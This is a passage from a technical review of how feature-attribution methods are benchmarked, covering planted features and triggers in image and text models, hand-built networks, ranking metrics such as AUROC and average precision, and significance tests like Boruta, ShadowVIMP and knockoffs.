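of the credit, which is all of it for r = 0.5 and at least 70% for r = 0.8. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but this didn't happen with the other alterations. This isn't necessarily a failure of SHAP, which divides up the model's output, not its accuracy.

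The same method works for text. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" or "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. These articles were then the only words informative about the label, and networks learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. People sometimes read a network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as attributions. In one network, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

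In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, and those in the first half were decoys. Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received an average of 12.0% of the attention, and the published figures imply that the decoys received 12.6%.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to look for shortcuts. Developers would first train a model that has to use a known feature, then check whether the method finds it.

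### Pasting objects into scenes

Researchers can also find out what a network uses by removing a feature from the test pictures. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, making 1,000 pictures of each combination. They used the same pictures to train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing, while the scene network's stayed above 90%. Removing the scenes reversed the results.

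Objects should therefore get more credit in the object network than in the scene network. This comparison doesn't require knowing an object's exact importance or assuming that objects are completely irrelevant to the scene network. They weren't completely irrelevant, since removing them made that network more confident in 86.7% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

Yang and Kim also trained networks to recognise scenes when a dog appeared in some of the scene classes. Bamboo forests always had a dog. If no other scene did, the dog was a strong clue, but if every scene had one, it was useless. The accuracy on bamboo forests confirmed this:

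| Scene classes with a dog | Accuracy with the dog | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 97% | 78% |
| 5 of 10 | 96% | 78% |
| 7 of 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 of 10 | 95% | 93% |

Among the methods that produce maps, only GradCAM followed this pattern closely. GradCAM makes a coarse map from the activity in a network's last convolutional layer. The other methods' scores changed much less, and guided backpropagation always showed the edges of the dog.

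In one test, Yang and Kim added a dog to each picture and adjusted the dog's pixels until the network's output was almost the same as before. They expected the attribution there to stay about the same too, but for most methods it rose noticeably in over 80% of the pictures. Plain gradients and GradCAM were the exceptions.

This figure may exaggerate the problem, because an unchanged output doesn't mean the network ignores the dog. Suppose the output is the sum of two pixels, both equal to 0.5, and the dog changes them to 1.5 and −0.5. The sum is still 1, but both pixels matter. Gradient times input gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 before the change and 1.5 and −0.5 after. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so the average would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 even though the attribution was correct both times.

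Zhou and colleagues raised a different objection to benchmarks with objects and backgrounds. If both predict the label, a network can rely on either one. They retested another study's data set, in which dogs and birds each had their own kind of background. The study's researchers had concluded that a correct attribution map should highlight only the background. But a network trained on this data was accurate with either the background or the animal alone.

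### Planting a trigger

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular answer when its input contains a particular trigger. Security researchers study trojans as attacks, but trojans are also useful for testing attribution methods. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) added 12 trojans to a standard image classifier by altering a small number of training pictures and their labels. For example, adding a smiley emoji to almost any picture made the model classify it as a bullfrog.

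The researchers measured how often each trigger worked on new pictures. Small patches, such as the emoji, worked 92% to 98% of the time, while objects that occurred naturally in the pictures, such as forks or doughnuts, worked only 31% to 43%. The test of attribution methods used only patches, so the trigger nearly always determined the answer.

Casper and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to 100 pictures with patches, using two network designs, and calculated how well each map correlated with the patch's location. Only six methods did better on average than an edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently. Occlusion slides a blank square over the picture and records how the prediction changes, so it is well suited to finding a compact patch. The researchers note that occlusion works poorly on very small features, very large ones, and groups of features.

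A successful trigger shows that the model uses the patch, but not that it uses every pixel in it. A patch covered about 8% of a training picture. If the model recognised the emoji by its mouth and eyes, and these made up half the patch, a perfect map of what the model used would have a correlation of only 0.69 with the full patch.

Some pixels outside the patch may also matter. Two of the four patches worked only on one kind of picture. A green star, for example, made the model classify wallets as orangutans, so the model had to recognise both the star and the wallet. If the test included such pictures, an attribution method was right to give the wallet some credit, but the benchmark counted this as an error.

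A later benchmark with triggers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), stresses that results also depend on how researchers process the attribution maps afterwards and which of the model's outputs they explain. Two studies can therefore rank the same methods differently even if they agree on which features the model uses.

### Setting the weights by hand

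Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it, so they knew exactly what it calculated. The network takes a picture with patches of four colours on a dark grey background and outputs which of the four colours has the most pixels.

To recognise a colour, the network checks its red, green and blue values. For each value N, a few ReLU units calculate I_N(x), which equals 1 if x = N and 0 for any other whole number. The network then combines the three results:

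C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

C is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers add up the matches for each colour. Each pixel of the winning colour therefore supports the answer, each pixel of another patch colour counts against it equally, and background pixels have no effect.

Real networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, so the researchers added connections that disturb the output whenever a new colour appears. Black is a new colour for this network because the background, which looks almost black, has red, green and blue values of 20, not zero.

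This small difference made Integrated Gradients fail. With the usual black baseline, it attributed importance to background pixels and scored below 0.5 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, but it passed with the correct grey baseline. Occlusion also needed the correct grey. LIME's result depended on how the software divided the picture into regions. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often mislabelled whether they supported the answer or counted against it.

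Researchers who set a network's weights by hand know what it calculates, but they still have to decide which features count as relevant. Replacing a background pixel with black changes this network's output because black triggers the extra connections. The background is therefore relevant in the functional sense, which covers every possible input. It is irrelevant only if we restrict the inputs to colours that occur in the data, as the researchers did. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline therefore measured an effect of black pixels that the benchmark wasn't meant to test.

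The network's colour detectors are also unusual because they respond only when all three values are within one unit of the target. This may affect gradient-based methods more than a trained network would. The researchers treat the test as a minimum requirement, so a method that fails isn't reliable for every network, and one that passes may still fail elsewhere.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-set weights to build a collection of smaller tests, each for one kind of behaviour. In one test, a feature carries important information when its value is zero, as heart rate would in a medical model. A method that multiplies by the input gives the feature no credit when this happens.

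Another test includes features that add the same amount to every class's score. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 1, which the network converts into probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Lee and colleagues count these features as irrelevant. But a method that explains the score of one class should give them credit, because they raise that score. Only a method that explains the probability should give them zero.

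Raskutti and colleagues also avoided training a model by using the formula behind the data as the model. The exception was impurity importance, which requires a trained decision tree.

### Checking the scores people use without ground truth

When researchers don't know which features are relevant, they often judge an attribution map by removing pixels and watching the prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested three scores of this kind:

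- Insertion starts with a blank picture and restores the pixels with the highest attributions first. The prediction should recover quickly.
- Deletion removes the pixels with the highest attributions first. The prediction should fall quickly.
- Sensitivity-N removes random sets of N pixels and checks whether the change in the prediction matches the sum of their attributions.

The researchers ranked attribution methods by each score, then compared each ranking with one based on the pixels they knew to be relevant. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

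| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours, disturbed by new colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Four colours, not disturbed by new colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| White pixels on black | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the network that new colours disturbed, insertion scores were almost unrelated to how well the methods found the relevant pixels. Insertion ranked Integrated Gradients first of eight methods, but it came seventh by known relevance. IBA, which blocks information inside the network to find what the prediction depends on, came second by known relevance but seventh by insertion and last by deletion.

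This probably happened because the scores replaced missing pixels with black, the same baseline that Integrated Gradients used. Restoring a background pixel from black to grey removed a disturbance, so insertion gave higher scores to maps that attributed importance to the background. A removal-based score can therefore favour a method because both represent missing features in the same wrong way.

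In the third network, black was the normal background, so removing a pixel didn't create an unfamiliar colour. The researchers also adapted the scores to that network's task, so its comparison with the other two is less direct.

Unfamiliar inputs can't explain all of the disagreement, because insertion still reached only 0.42 when new colours had no effect. Insertion depends only on the order of the pixels, while the ranking by known relevance also used the sizes of their attributions. A map can put the relevant pixels first and still assign too much attribution to the irrelevant ones.

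With only eight methods, even a correlation of 0.65 could easily occur by chance between unrelated rankings. The correlations that the researchers report for the first network also don't match the ranks they list. Recalculating from those ranks gives −0.36 for insertion, −0.19 for deletion and 0.02 for Sensitivity-N. It isn't clear which figures are right, but insertion is a poor guide to the known relevance in both versions.

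This matters for any study that removes features to decide which attribution method is best, including the blurring test by Binder and colleagues. A large fall in the prediction may mean that the removed pixels were important, or that the model can't handle the altered picture properly. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by filling the gaps with values that occur in the data. They can also first test the score on a model whose relevant features are known, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for attribution methods.

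The same problem affects ground truth obtained from a trained model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) systematically changes parts of an input and treats the effect on the prediction as each part's true importance, which avoids assuming that the model learned the rule behind the data. But if the changes produce inputs that the model can't handle normally, a part that usually doesn't affect the prediction can appear important, as the grey background did when the researchers replaced it with black.

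## How is agreement between a ranking and known relevance measured?

Once researchers know which features are relevant, they usually score each ranking with a single number. The choice of measure matters because some measures hardly change when an irrelevant feature is ranked first.

Suppose a model has ten features, of which three are relevant (A, B and C) and seven are noise. An attribution method gives these absolute scores, which add up to 1:

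| Rank | Feature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a noise feature | 0.30 |
| 2 | A | 0.25 |
| 3 | B | 0.20 |
| 4 | C | 0.10 |
| 5 to 10 | the other six noise features | 0.025 each |

The method has found every relevant feature, but a person who looks only at the top of the list sees noise.

### Measures that need only a relevant/irrelevant label

Precision among the top k is the share of the k highest-ranked features that are relevant. In the example, two of the top three are relevant, so top-3 precision is 0.67. The result depends on k, and would be 0 for k = 1 and 0.75 for k = 4. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) calls the choice of k an open question. Most benchmarks set k to the number of relevant features.

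When k equals the number of relevant features, each relevant feature missing from the top k is replaced by an irrelevant one, so this version penalises false positives and omissions equally. *EXACT* (2024), which presents a benchmarking platform, nevertheless describes it as penalising false positives more than omissions. Penalising omissions is a drawback if the model uses only some of the relevant features. Wilming and colleagues instead compute precision above the lowest score threshold that still excludes at least 90% of the irrelevant features, so relevant features with low scores don't count against the method.

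AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the AUC of earlier sections:

AUROC = (relevant–irrelevant pairs with the relevant feature ranked higher) / (all relevant–irrelevant pairs)

A tied pair counts as half. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The top noise feature ranks above A, B and C, and the other 18 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 18/21 = 0.857.

Average precision goes down the list, computes precision at the rank of each relevant feature, and averages the results:

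AP = (1/R) · Σ (precision among the top rⱼ)

R is the number of relevant features and rⱼ is the rank of relevant feature j. In the example, AP = (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.639.

Noise mass uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order:

noise mass = (sum of |score| over irrelevant features) / (sum of |score| over all features)

In this example, the share of attribution that falls on irrelevant features is 0.30 + 6 × 0.025 = 0.45. Some studies instead report the share that falls on relevant features, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls relevance mass accuracy and Zhang and colleagues call soft precision.

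A high noise mass doesn't always mean that noise ranks high. If the seven noise features had shared the 0.45 equally, each would have scored 0.064 and ranked below C. The other three measures would then be perfect, but noise mass would still be 0.45. Squaring all the scores would reduce it to 0.20 without changing the ranking.

For images, *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) also uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much attribution would have to move, and how far, to match the known relevant area. Attribution one pixel outside that area therefore adds less to the distance than the same amount in the opposite corner. The measure depends on distances between pixels, and the columns of a table have no equivalent distances.

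### Measures that need graded relevance

If researchers also know how relevant each feature is, they can check whether the ranking puts the relevant features in the right order. If A matters more than B, and B more than C, the ranking should place A above B and B above C.

Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of values, with tied features sharing their average rank. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. In the example, it is 0.66.

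Kendall correlation counts pairs of features. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature first and discordant if they don't. The version that allows for ties is

τ = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs untied in the truth × pairs untied in the ranking)

Of the 45 pairs in the example, 21 are concordant and 3 are discordant. The seven noise features all have a true relevance of zero, so only 24 pairs are untied in true relevance. The ranking has 30 untied pairs, so τ = (21 − 3)/√(24 × 30) = 0.67. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses a similar measure, the fraction of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, to compare attribution methods with each other.

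Rank-biased overlap, which Létoffé and colleagues used to compare SHAP with nuSHAP, gives more weight to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · A(d)

A(d) is the proportion of the top d features that the two rankings share, and the sum runs over all depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The persistence p, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the weights fall. With p = 0.5, half of the total weight goes to comparing each ranking's top feature. These differ in the example, and RBO is only 0.30. With p = 0.9, RBO is 0.75.

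### The same mistake in a longer list

Adding 90 more noise features, each with the same raw score as the six at the bottom, would leave the mistake at the top of the list unchanged but improve several measures a great deal. The last two columns show the average result for a random ranking or, for noise mass, the result if all features had equal scores.

| Measure | 10 features | 100 features | No information, 10 | No information, 100 |
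|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 precision | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.857 | 0.990 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.639 | 0.639 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Spearman | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Noise mass | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

AUROC is now almost perfect because the relevant feature ranks above the noise feature in 288 of the 291 pairs. The two correlations rise for the same reason. All three measures can therefore be high even when a noise feature ranks first, especially when the list is long.

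Top-3 precision doesn't improve, but it doesn't depend on the order within the top three. A different ranking of the ten features, with the relevant ones in first, second and sixth place, has the same top-3 precision (0.67) and AUROC (0.857) as the original, even though its top two features are both relevant. Average precision separates the two rankings, with 0.83 for this one and 0.64 for the original.

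Researchers often recommend average precision when few features are relevant. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports it for this reason, and *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, gives an example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason. They studied classifiers, but the mathematics also applies to features:

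AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AP = 1 − q · mean of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

Both means run over the scores t of the relevant features. FPR(t) is the share of irrelevant features that score at least t, F(t) is the share of all features that do, and q is the share of features that are irrelevant. F(t) is small near the top of the list, so dividing by it gives mistakes there more weight. McDermott and colleagues proved that swapping two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises average precision more near the top.

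The choice of metric should therefore depend on which mistakes matter. Most people read a feature ranking from the top, so average precision or RBO with a small p suits them. AUROC is better for a biologist who wants to find every relevant gene and may care as much about one ranked 60th as one ranked near the top. The choice doesn't always change the conclusion. In the suppressor benchmark, Wilming and colleagues got similar results with AUROC and average precision.

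### Comparing with no information

A top-3 precision of 0.67 is weak evidence when there are only ten features, because a random ranking does at least as well 18% of the time, compared with 0.2% when there are 100 features. An average precision of 0.639 is also stronger evidence with 100 features than with ten.

This makes average precision hard to compare between tasks. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one particular group of atoms in a molecule. Two attribution methods for such networks had similar average precision on different tasks, 0.678 for GNNExplainer and 0.658 for SubgraphX. Relevant atoms made up 68% of a molecule on average in GNNExplainer's task, so giving every atom the same score would also have achieved 0.678. In SubgraphX's task they made up only 14.5%. The AUROCs differed much more, at 0.50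 for GNNExplainer and 0.82 for SubgraphX.

The same study also shows that mean AUROC can be high even when most rankings contain errors. Matuszek and colleagues rebuilt one network so that Integrated Gradients would spread credit to irrelevant atoms. The method ranked all relevant atoms above all irrelevant ones in only 7.6% of molecules, but the mean AUROC was still 0.97. If three of 20 atoms are relevant, roughly as in this task, putting one irrelevant atom first in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers AUROC only to 0.94.

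An AUROC of 1 guarantees that some threshold separates the relevant features from the others, but Matuszek and colleagues point out that a user who doesn't know which features are relevant can't tell where that threshold is.

### Ties among irrelevant features

All irrelevant features have a true relevance of zero, so any order among them is correct. Spearman and Kendall correlation still penalise a method that gives them slightly different scores. In the example, if the scores of the noise features at the bottom differed slightly, Spearman correlation would fall from 0.66 to 0.59 with ten features, and from 0.85 to 0.29 with 100.

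Even a method that put A, B and C at the top in the right order couldn't reach 1 in this situation. If m of the n features have zero relevance and the method's scores never tie, the highest possible Spearman correlation is

√(1 − (m³ − m)/(n³ − n))

The maximum is 0.81 for the ten features and 0.30 for the hundred, so a result of 0.29 for the hundred may look poor even though it is close to the maximum. One remedy is to count only the pairs that differ in true relevance. In the ten-feature example, this gives (21 − 3)/24 = 0.75 regardless of how the noise features are ordered at the bottom.

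Ties in a method's own scores cause a different problem when a benchmark puts the relevant features in the first columns, as many do. If the software leaves tied features in column order, a method that gives every feature the same score will appear to have perfect precision. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe the same effect in search engines, where sorting tied documents by ID puts them in the same order in both rankings and inflates the overlap.

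Corsi and Urbano recommend different versions of RBO depending on what a tie means. If the order of the tied items is unknown, they average over all possible orders, as in the table above. If the items are truly equal, they give them all the highest rank in their group. Features with zero relevance are truly equal, but with p = 0.5 the choice makes little difference here, since RBO is 0.31 instead of 0.30.

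### Signed or absolute scores

The calculations so far used absolute scores. Suppose the noise feature's signed score was −0.30, meaning that, according to the method, it lowered the prediction. Sorting the signed scores from highest to lowest would put that feature last, so top-3 precision, AUROC and average precision would all be perfect and the mistake would go undetected. A bar chart sorted by absolute size would still show the feature first.

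Noise mass also depends on how negative scores are handled. Ignoring them would lower noise mass from 0.45 to 0.21. Adding up the signed scores would give −0.38, which cannot be a share because it is negative.

Absolute scores ignore mistakes about direction, but measures that check the signs separately can find them. One such measure is sign agreement, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes as the share of the top k features that have the same sign in both rankings. Zhang and colleagues compared positive scores with the pixels that supported the answer and negative scores with those that counted against it. DeepSHAP failed both comparisons but passed when they ignored signs. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also uses a precision measure that covers both supporting and opposing evidence.

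Colour images add another choice, because each pixel has three scores. CLEVR-XAI tried ten ways of combining them into one positive number and reported the best result for each method and measure. Someone with real images wouldn't know which of the ten to use, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### A benchmark with 20 features

Katakam's *AGOP-IxG* applies three of these measures to tabular data. Each of its three tasks has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. A formula computes a score for each class from some of the features, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five features. The sparse task uses five features in formulas such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and the interaction task uses six in formulas such as x₀x₁ + x₂. The other features, 15 in the first two tasks and 14 in the third,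 are irrelevant to the label.

Katakam also proposes a new attribution method, a filtered form of gradient times input:

scoreⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) · (M g)ⱼ

Here x̄ⱼ is the feature's mean and g is the gradient of the predicted class's score. The matrix M is the average of g gᵀ over the training rows, without the directions in which the gradient is usually weak. It strengthens the parts of the gradient that are large across the data and shrinks the rest.

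The table gives the average noise mass over four repetitions.

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Equal scores for all features | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

All four methods did better than giving every feature an equal score, though LIME did only slightly better in the interaction task. In the linear task, LIME had the highest top-5 precision, 0.915 against 0.895 for AGOP-IxG, but the difference is too small to matter because both figures varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between repetitions. LIME's noise mass was more than twice that of AGOP-IxG. It usually ranked the relevant features first but also gave small scores to many noise features.

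The other two measures, top-5 precision and Spearman correlation, are harder to interpret in the sparse task, where AGOP-IxG and SHAP both scored about 0.51 on each. Each class's formula in that task uses only two or three of the five relevant features. In the linear task, Katakam took the true relevance from a single class's formula. If the sparse task works the same way, the "true" top five includes two or three features picked arbitrarily from those tied at zero relevance. The highest possible Spearman correlation would then be 0.52 for rows with two relevant features and 0.62 for rows with three, so a correlation of 0.51 could be a good result.

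The noise mass has a different complication, which is that some of it may correctly describe what the networks use. The networks classified every training row correctly, but 92%, 85% and 84% of new rows in the three tasks. Katakam attributes the errors in the sparse and interaction tasks to the random noise in the labels. If that is right, about 600 of the 4,000 training labels in each of these tasks contradicted the underlying formula, and the network memorised them. The noise features could have helped it do so, as the gene labels did in the neoantigen study.

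Katakam scored only test rows that the network classified correctly, to avoid rows where the network might have relied on the wrong features. But a network that has learned to use a noise feature can still use it on rows it classifies correctly.

AGOP-IxG's low noise mass could partly come from hiding the network's use of noise features. If the gradients of different features vary independently, M multiplies each gradient by its own average square. A noise feature whose gradient is typically a third of a relevant feature's would then get 1/27 of the relevant feature's score, instead of a third. This helps someone who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it understates how much the network relies on noise. Shuffling the noise columns in the test data and measuring how much the network's outputs change would help measure that reliance.

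## How can the problem be detected when the relevant features are unknown?

Measures such as noise mass need a list of irrelevant features, which real data doesn't include. Analysts can create an irrelevant feature by shuffling a column or adding random numbers, then check its score. If a real feature scores no higher than this null control, its rank isn't evidence that it matters. González's shuffled gene labels were one such control. Several other tests use a different kind of meaningless column or remove the feature being tested, and this choice determines which errors they can detect.

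### Shuffling one column and refitting

Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowVIMP*, describe a test for random forests that takes one feature at a time:

1. Train a forest and record the feature's permutation importance.
2. Shuffle the feature's column, train a new forest on the altered data, and record the importance of the shuffled column.
3. Repeat step 2 many times to find out what the column scores by chance.

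Unlike ordinary permutation importance, this test shuffles the column before training, so the forest can overfit the meaningless column just as it could overfit the real one. If k of B shuffles score at least as high as the real column, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 99 shuffles, two of which match or beat the real column, p is 0.03. With B shuffles, p can never fall below 1/(B + 1), as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes in proposing the same kind of test for explanations in general. This limit matters when there are many features, because a Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features to keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. For 5,000 features, the threshold is 0.00001. Reaching it takes about 100,000 shuffles per feature, or half a billion forests in total.

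The test assumes that shuffling breaks only the link between the feature and the target, but it also breaks the feature's links to the other columns. Müller and colleagues simulated twelve irrelevant features, four of them correlated with each other at 0.9. A test at the 5% level should select each irrelevant feature in about 5% of data sets. This test selected the uncorrelated features in 6.6% of data sets on average and the correlated features in 32%. Forests tend to give correlated features slightly higher permutation importance even when no feature predicts the target, and shuffling a column removes this advantage.

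Shuffling the target instead leaves all the columns and their correlations intact, and each retraining gives a baseline score for every feature. But the new model has no signal to learn, so it may use the noise columns differently from the original model.

### Random probes

A control that takes less computation is a probe, a column of random numbers added to the data. In *Powershap*, Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022) add a probe, train a model on 80% of the rows, and compute mean absolute SHAP values on the rest. They repeat this at least ten times, with a new random column and a new split each time. A feature's p-value is the share of runs in which it scores below the random column's average. With ten runs, a feature that never scores below that average gets p = 0, whereas the formula above would give 1/11, or 0.09. They acknowledge that their p-values are too small, and accept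 this to save runs.

*LLpowershap* (Madakkatel and Hyppönen, 2024) applies a stricter test by adding five random columns with different distributions and comparing each feature with the highest-scoring of the five in each run. It also replaces ordinary SHAP values with Shapley values for the model's error. The table shows its results for simulated data with 5,000 rows and 500 features. The noise counts are averages over data sets in which 3% to 90% of the features were relevant.

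| Method | What a feature has to beat | Found, of 50 relevant | Found, of 250 relevant | Noise features selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| powershap | Average of one random column | 50 | 214 | 3.92 |
| LLpowershap | Best of five random columns | 50 | 201 | 0.88 |
| BorutaShap | Best of 500 shuffled columns | 34 | 66 | 0.04 |
| shapicant | Its own score after shuffling the target | 42 | 85 | 1.04 |

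A higher threshold excludes more irrelevant features but also excludes weak relevant ones. The simulation didn't test the methods on duplicate or redundant features.

One likely reason that powershap selects noise features is that their values stay the same in every run, so any accidental link to the target persists. The random column changes in every run, so its accidental links average out.

Probes should also resemble the real columns. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) recommends making them by shuffling copies of those columns, because synthetic noise could differ in scale, skewness or cardinality and distort the comparison.

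### Shadow features and the Boruta count

Boruta gives every feature such a copy, called its shadow. Kursa (2018), in *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns*, describes the procedure:

1. Add a shuffled copy of each column to the data.
2. Train a model and compute the importance of all the columns.
3. Give a hit to every real feature that scores above the best shadow.
4. Repeat with new shadows, and count each feature's hits.

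Boruta confirms a feature that gets a hit in significantly more than half of the runs and rejects one that gets a hit in significantly fewer. If each run were a fair coin toss, the probability of at least 17 hits in 20 runs would be

(1140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0013

The four numbers count the ways to get 17, 18, 19 and 20 hits. For 100 features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/100 = 0.0005, so 17 hits aren't enough. The probability of at least 18 hits is about 0.0002, which is below the threshold.

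These probabilities overstate the evidence that a feature is relevant, because every run uses the same rows. Suppose all 100 features are noise of the same kind, so the real columns have the same distribution as a set of shadows. In half of all data sets, the best real column scores above the median of the best shadow's scores across runs. It will therefore get a hit in more than half of the runs, and with enough runs Boruta will confirm it. The chance of at least one false selection approaches 50% as runs are added, however strict the threshold for the number of hits. A p-value of 0.0002 shows that the feature reliably outscores the shadows on these rows, but its score may still come from a chance pattern in the sample.

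Müller and colleagues call Boruta a heuristic because it repeats its test after every run without correcting for the repetition, and because the test assumes, without good reason, that a noise feature beats the best of many shadow features half the time. In five simulations, Boruta selected at least one irrelevant feature in 18% to 95% of data sets.

Errors can still be few compared with the number of features. Kursa tested a faster relative of Boruta on gene data after shuffling the values or the labels, so that no feature was relevant. The faster method wrongly selected roughly one feature in 10,000, and Boruta selected a few times as many.

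Using the best shadow's score as the threshold for every feature also causes Boruta to miss relevant features. In the simulation by Strobl and colleagues with one informative two-category feature, Boruta found that feature in only 47% of data sets, probably because the shadow of a twenty-category column often scored higher. The problem can be worse with impurity importance, which gives higher scores to columns with many categories. *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data* (2026) reports a test with ten relevant features. Two versions of Boruta found all ten, but the version based on impurity importance missed the one with a small effect because some shadows scored too high.

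Shadows can also be used to decide when to stop training. *Probing for sparse and fast variable selection with model-based boosting* (Thomas, Hepp and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a form of boosting that adds one feature's effect at a time. Training ends as soon as the algorithm picks a shadow, because the best improvement then available comes from noise. The usual method is to stop where the estimated prediction error is lowest. In most of the paper's 12 simulated settings, more than half of the features selected that way were irrelevant. On real data about vitamin production in bacteria, with 71 samples and 4,088 genes, the usual method kept 50 genes and the shadow rule kept 10.

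### Shadows that keep their correlations

Boruta shuffles each column separately, so its shadows are unrelated to one another. In the simulation with twelve irrelevant features, Boruta selected the correlated ones in 34% to 37% of data sets and the others in 5% to 11%. ShadowVIMP, proposed by Müller and colleagues, shuffles whole rows of features, so if size and lift are correlated across flats, their shadows are too. It then compares each feature's median importance over many runs with the scores of that feature's own shadow, so a yes-or-no feature doesn't have to score higher than the shadow of a twenty-category one.

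With 1,000 runs, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001, too large for a strict correction. ShadowVIMP therefore pools the scores of all the shadows. It first rescales each shadow's scores to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and rescales the real feature's scores using its own shadow's mean and standard deviation. With 5,000 features, 1,000 runs then give five million null scores. To save time, ShadowVIMP normally discards weak features after two shorter rounds.

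The p-values allow two kinds of correction for multiple testing. Holm's method limits the chance of selecting any irrelevant feature. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. The table shows the share of relevant features found and the false discovery rate, averaged over 100 data sets of 100 rows. ShadowVIMP and single-column shuffling had a target false discovery rate of 5%, whereas Boruta produces no p-values to correct.

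| Simulated data | ShadowVIMP | Boruta | Shuffling one column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 features, 30 relevant | 76% found, 5% false | 70% found, 11% false | – |
| 5,000 features, 150 relevant | 96% found, 4% false | 83% found, 1% false | – |
| 10 features, 5 relevant | 94% found, 2% false | 98% found, 9% false | 93% found, 2% false |
| 5 features with different numbers of values, 1 relevant | 92% found, 5% false | 47% found, 15% false | 82% found, 6% false |
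| 12 features, none relevant | a false selection in 6% of data sets | in 63% | in 14% |

Correcting for multiple testing can greatly reduce the number of features selected. Müller and colleagues applied ShadowVIMP to 130 possible markers of Alzheimer's disease, measured in 333 people. It selected 60 markers without a correction, 46 with the Benjamini–Hochberg method and 16 with Holm's. An earlier study of these markers kept the 15 highest-ranked ones, a rule that would select 15 even if none were relevant.

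ShadowVIMP's shadows are unrelated to the target and to every real column. A feature that predicts the target only because it is correlated with a relevant one should therefore get a higher importance score than its shadow. Selecting it is correct if the goal is to find features that carry information about the target, but its selection doesn't show that it adds information that the other features lack.

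### Knockoffs and conditional tests

A knockoff is a synthetic column that keeps a feature's relations to the other features but has no link of its own to the target, so it tests for conditional relevance. *Network knockoffs* (2026) gives two requirements for a set of knockoffs. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the columns unchanged, and the knockoffs must add no information about the target once the real features are known.

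The analyst trains a model on both sets of columns and takes the difference in importance:

Wⱼ = (importance of feature j) − (importance of its knockoff)

For a conditionally irrelevant feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the false discovery rate at or below q, the procedure selects the features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive cut-off for which

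(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If 30 features score above t and two score below −t, the estimated rate is (2 + 1)/30, or 10%. Because of the added 1, the procedure at q = 10% selects either at least ten features or none, so it can't confirm a list of three.

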